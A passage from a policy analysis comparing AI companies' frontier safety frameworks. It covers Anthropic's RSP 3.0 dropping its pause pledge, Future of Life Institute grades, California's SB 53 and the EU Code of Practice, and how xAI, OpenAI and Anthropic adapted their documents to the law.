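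| Radiological and nuclear weapons | Covered | Removed |
| Reports on overall risk | None | Every three to six months |

Anthropic's new AI research threshold is no vaguer than the old one, because it has a fixed baseline, unlike Google DeepMind's "historical rates", but a model will reach it later. Anthropic had previously promised to write an affirmative case at the lower threshold, explaining how it had reduced the risk to an acceptable level. It now only recommends that the industry make a "strong argument" of this kind.

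Anthropic kept the safeguards it already had. It also promised to make a significant effort to match a competitor's safeguards if they cost about the same and it has strong evidence that they work better. It published a Frontier Safety Roadmap with dated goals for security and other work, though it says these are not "hard commitments".

Anthropic had two main reasons for the change. First, it blames "a collective action problem" in the new text. The total risk depends on every leading developer, and a careful company that stopped alone would fall behind and lose its influence over safety while less careful ones carried on. Second, the old rules gave Anthropic a reason not to admit that a model had crossed a threshold, because the admission would trigger expensive safeguards or even a halt.

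The second reason is more relevant to judging frameworks in general. A strict consequence is only useful if someone honestly reports the condition that triggers it. When a company measures its own model and bears the consequences of the result, making those consequences stricter can lead it to measure less honestly. Anthropic responded by softening the consequence. It could instead have had someone else do the measuring, but it argues that no well-established organisations exist to review its reports more broadly. Williams and Freund reply that Anthropic could help create them, for instance by committing to use them.

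They first reacted rather negatively to version 3.0, and they still expect that dropping the promise to pause makes Anthropic more likely to deploy models with unacceptable risks. Breaking that promise would have drawn scrutiny from the public and perhaps regulators. A report in which Anthropic admits that the risk is too high and explains why it is going ahead will not have the same effect. They also worry that companies that modelled their frameworks on Anthropic's will drop their own promises to pause without adopting the new reports.

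After studying version 3.0 more closely, they took a more positive view, in particular because the roadmap and the new reports make Anthropic more transparent. They were also less concerned than others about the loss of the promise to pause, partly because they already thought Anthropic was unlikely to pause and partly because the promise had always had an exception. The original exception covered only an "extreme emergency", such as a reckless bad actor close to causing a global catastrophe. In version 2.0, Anthropic widened it into its marginal-risk clause about competitors. Of the three options they describe, they prefer that Anthropic drop the promise and explain itself. The other two are to pause and fall behind, or to use the exception while arguing that its own contribution to the risk was small.

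Anthropic was right to explain the change, and Stelling and colleagues cite its explanation as an example for the others, but the change is still a retreat. The new framework is easier to check in one respect, because anyone can see whether a report has appeared within six months, whereas the old commitment to pause depended on Anthropic's own judgement of its risk. But outsiders can now check mostly whether Anthropic has described the danger. A report needs independent review only if the model is extremely capable and Anthropic decides that it has redacted the report significantly.

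METR's *Published company policies* lists three more versions of Anthropic's framework in April and May 2026, and then a version 3.4. Anthropic had published only five versions in the two and a half years up to February. Frequent revision can show care, but it also makes it harder for outsiders to know which promises are in force.

### The 2026 AI Safety Index

In July 2026 the Future of Life Institute's reviewers found that Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta had all weakened or abandoned pledges to pause as their models approached agreed danger levels. One reviewer thought that Anthropic's retreat had "undermined safety frameworks across the board". Yet the institute's grades for safety frameworks mostly went up from the previous summer:

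| Company | July 2025 | July 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | C | B- |
| OpenAI | C | C+ |
| Google DeepMind | D+ | C |
| Meta | D+ | C- |
| xAI | D+ | D |

The institute describes the new documents as fuller but says they have "weak teeth", because they sometimes lack numerical thresholds, independent audits and clear authority to decide. That would explain how grades could rise while the promise to stop got weaker. Meta, for example, added detail about how it identifies risks and introduced provisions on loss of control, which its first framework left out. A one-step difference in grade means little, because the reviewers chose their own weights for the indicators and the panel changed slightly between editions.

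In December 2025 the Future of Life Institute credited xAI with setting numerical thresholds but noted that xAI didn't specify how crossing one would trigger safeguards. By July the institute considered the thresholds "effectively non-binding". This is a little harsh, because xAI calls its limit on dangerous answers a criterion for deployment, which implies that it won't release a model that fails. But xAI doesn't say who would enforce this, and it had recently released a major model without a model card.

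Axios cautioned that the institute has long pushed for aggressive action against catastrophic AI risk, and that several panel members share its concerns. A less worried panel might well have given higher grades. The finding about pauses depends less on the panel's opinions, because readers can compare the documents themselves. It is best supported for Anthropic, whose change nobody disputes. OpenAI's revised framework lets the company adjust its requirements in response to competitors. In its summary, the institute says only that Meta had backslid.

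These companies still discuss pauses. According to the institute's report, Anthropic and OpenAI each endorsed having the option to slow or pause development, and Google DeepMind's chief executive said he would support a pause. All of them made this conditional on well-resourced competitors in several countries, including China, stopping at the same time under terms that others can verify. Companies used to state in their frameworks what they would do alone, but none of these companies undertook to pause first. The proposals also left open what would start or end a pause.

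### What the law requires

California's legislature passed SB 53 in September 2025. Governor Gavin Newsom had vetoed a more demanding bill, SB 1047, a year earlier and then asked a group of experts for a new approach, according to an analysis by the state's Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *SB 53* (2025). Under the new law, each large frontier developer has to publish a framework and follow it. The framework must describe how the company:

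- sets and assesses thresholds for catastrophic risk, and applies safeguards
- uses outside assessors
- protects unreleased model weights
- responds to serious incidents
- governs itself internally
- manages the risks of using its own models inside the company
- decides when to update the document

This is close to the list of components that METR found in the voluntary frameworks. The law sets no minimum standard for most of them. For example, a company must describe its approach to thresholds, but it chooses the thresholds itself.

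Unlike the Seoul text, SB 53 specifies how much harm counts. xAI's framework (2025) reproduces the law's definition of catastrophic risk, which is a foreseeable and material risk that a model contributes to killing or seriously injuring more than 50 people, or to more than $1 billion in damage, in a single incident. The harm must come from expert-level help with a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon, from a cyberattack or serious crime that a model carries out without meaningful human oversight, or from a model that evades control.

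The EU Code is a voluntary way for providers of general-purpose models with systemic risk, broadly the most capable models, to meet their compulsory duties under the AI Act. Signatories give their full frameworks to the EU's AI Office, and the public may see only a summary. The Code sets stricter requirements for a framework's content than SB 53 does. Signatories must define measurable risk tiers based on what a model can do, explain what makes a risk acceptable and leave a safety margin. They must also consider four specific dangers: chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons; cyberattacks; loss of control; and harmful manipulation.

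| | Seoul commitments | SB 53 | EU Code of Practice |
|---|---|---|---|
| Status | Voluntary | Law | Voluntary way to comply with the AI Act |
| Thresholds | Set by the company | Set by the company | Set by the company, but measurable |
| Full text goes to | The public | The public, with limited redactions | The AI Office |
| Changes | Public, with reasons | Public, with reasons, within 30 days | Recorded, with reasons |
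| Maximum fine | None | $1 million per violation | 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher |

For a company with $10 billion in annual revenue, the maximum European fine would be $300 million, compared with $1 million for one violation in California. The European fine comes from the AI Act, since the Code has no fines of its own. Stelling and colleagues add that it remains legally unclear what would count as a company violating its own framework in California.

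### How three companies responded

xAI updated its framework on 30 December 2025, two days before SB 53 took effect, and turned its voluntary document into its legal one. Most of the text is the same as in August. In the description of one biology test, a footnote and a page number from the August version have ended up in the middle of a sentence, evidently because someone pasted the old text without checking it. This is better evidence of haste than anything in the February 2025 frameworks.

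Most of xAI's changes follow the law. It replaced its figure of a hundred deaths with the legal definition, which sets the figure at 50 deaths or serious injuries and also covers a model that evades control. It also named three security measures that weren't in the August version: encrypted weights, access controls and real-time monitoring for unauthorised transfers. It kept its two numerical limits and its remark that it planned to add more.

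xAI revised its framework again in June 2026, borrowing terms from the EU Code (xAI, 2026). In the passage on standards, it kept the references to official standards but removed a mention of the Frontier Model Forum's best practices and an example of how it would apply them. Again, the framework came to look more like the expected form, while at least this passage became less specific.

Anthropic released a Frontier Compliance Framework, separate from its Responsible Scaling Policy, on 19 December 2025, making it the first major AI company to set out its plans for California's new law, SB 53, according to Bloomberg Government's *Anthropic Reveals California AI Safety Law Compliance Plan* (2025). Anthropic's *Sharing our compliance framework for California's Transparency in Frontier AI Act* (2025) explains that the compliance framework is for SB 53 and other legal requirements, while the Responsible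 Scaling Policy remains a voluntary account of what Anthropic considers best practice.

Stelling and colleagues had to choose one of the two frameworks to score, and they picked version 2.2 of the Responsible Scaling Policy because it was "more comprehensive". They made this judgment in a footnote without scoring both, but they had read a great many frameworks closely.

Two months later, in Version 3.0 of its voluntary policy, Anthropic stopped covering radiological and nuclear risks and removed its references to cyber operations. The compliance framework still covers these threats, as well as chemical and biological weapons, sabotage by AI and loss of control. Anthropic did not explain the removals, though Williams and Freund suggest that it may no longer expect these threats to lead to a catastrophe.

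OpenAI followed with a new document on 28 May 2026 and wrote in the announcement that its Preparedness Framework "remains the foundation" of its approach (OpenAI, 2026). SB 53 had been in force for almost five months by then, but the date alone doesn't show that OpenAI broke the law, because it had a public voluntary framework throughout.

OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework* is meant to meet "baseline legal requirements", and in several places it is thinner than the company's voluntary Preparedness Framework. OpenAI promises not to deploy a model whose remaining risk is above an acceptable level, but doesn't repeat its explicit promise to halt development of a "critical" model. It "may solicit" outside experts' views. The details of who decides on deployment are only in the Preparedness Framework.

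The section on harmful manipulation is the clearest example in these documents of form without substance. OpenAI's 2023 framework had a category for persuasion, but Stelling and colleagues found that its 2025 revision didn't cover harmful manipulation. The legal framework restores the subject under a heading among the risk tiers, but it defines no tiers there and OpenAI commits to nothing by including it. OpenAI explains that its approach is still exploratory and that monitoring after release may work better than testing beforehand, and it may be right.

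Elsewhere the legal framework is reasonably precise. For biological and chemical weapons, a model reaches the middle tier if it gives a novice meaningful help in creating a known threat, compared with the tools available in 2021. This baseline doesn't rise as competitors' models improve. OpenAI says it applied the relevant parts of the Preparedness Framework, so the law may not be the reason for this precision. The cyber tiers are less precise. OpenAI calls them measurable, but they rely on phrases such as "substantial capability uplift" and contain no scores.

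OpenAI also took its definition of severe harm from the law. The definition includes risks that a model contributes to more than 50 deaths or $1 billion in losses, a far lower threshold than the one in OpenAI's voluntary framework.

OpenAI and xAI similarly adopted the law's specific requirements, such as the figure of 50 people, but mostly kept their existing wording or used something looser where the law left the choice to them. This suggests that a Seoul text with a few minimum standards would have produced firmer documents in February 2025, although companies can refuse a voluntary text but not a law.

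Writing a framework with the expected headings is also getting easier. METR's *Safety and Security Framework* (2025), a sample based mainly on the EU Code, includes example wording and placeholder sections that any developer may copy. A company could use it to save time for the difficult parts, or it could fill in the placeholders and do no further work.

### Whether an enforceable text binds more

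A short framework that a government can enforce might still constrain a company more than a long one the company can drop at any time. Anthropic made this argument when it released its compliance framework, writing that SB 53 ensures companies can't quietly abandon their commitments as models get more capable or competition intensifies.

The argument is strong for publishing requirements. When xAI released Grok 4 without a model card in July 2025, it faced only criticism. A large developer that did the same now would break California law, because SB 53 requires a report on each new frontier model. Unexplained revisions are also riskier now. In its legal framework, OpenAI promises to publish and justify material changes within 30 days, and to assess the framework at least once a year. The Seoul signatories had also agreed to explain their changes, but Stelling and colleagues found that xAI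 and Google DeepMind hadn't clearly done so. SB 53 also protects whistleblowers, which makes it more likely that someone will find out about a breach.

The law's effect is much weaker for thresholds and halts. A company that may be fined for breaking its own framework has a reason to promise less in it. Stelling and colleagues acknowledge that detailed commitments can create legal liability, and a company can avoid most of it by writing "may". For example, OpenAI can hardly violate a statement that it may consult experts. A $1 million fine is also trivial compared with the cost of delaying a leading model, so it would mainly affect the company's reputation.

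SB 53 doesn't stop a company from openly weakening its commitments either. Anthropic removed its pause commitment, its most important promise, less than two months after the law took effect. The commitment was in the voluntary policy, but moving it to the compliance framework beforehand wouldn't have prevented its removal, because the law requires a company to publish and justify a change, not to get permission for one. Anthropic did publish its reasons, which is roughly what the law would have required.

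European regulators have more power. The AI Office can judge whether a signatory's tiers are measurable and its safeguards adequate, and the possible fines are large enough to matter. The full framework may contain detail that the public summary leaves out, so a company could be more tightly bound than its published text suggests. Independent reviewers such as SaferAI and the Future of Life Institute couldn't confirm this and would have to rely on the AI Office for checks they now do themselves.

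SB 53 also exempts smaller companies. Anthropic approves of this because a start-up's models are unlikely to cause a catastrophe. But the exemption probably means the law will not improve the thinnest voluntary documents, such as Cohere's. The wealthiest developers already had better ones.

Having two documents also lets Anthropic and OpenAI keep their more ambitious promises in a voluntary policy, where the fines don't apply, and put what the law requires in the other. xAI has only one document. If it released a model that answered one in ten of its restricted biology and chemistry questions, California could cite the limit of fewer than one in twenty in xAI's legal framework of December 2025. OpenAI's corresponding promise is to keep risk "within acceptable levels", and OpenAI decides what is acceptable. On this point xAI, which has the lowest grade of the five companies, has made the promise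 that would be easiest to enforce, provided that California could obtain its test results.
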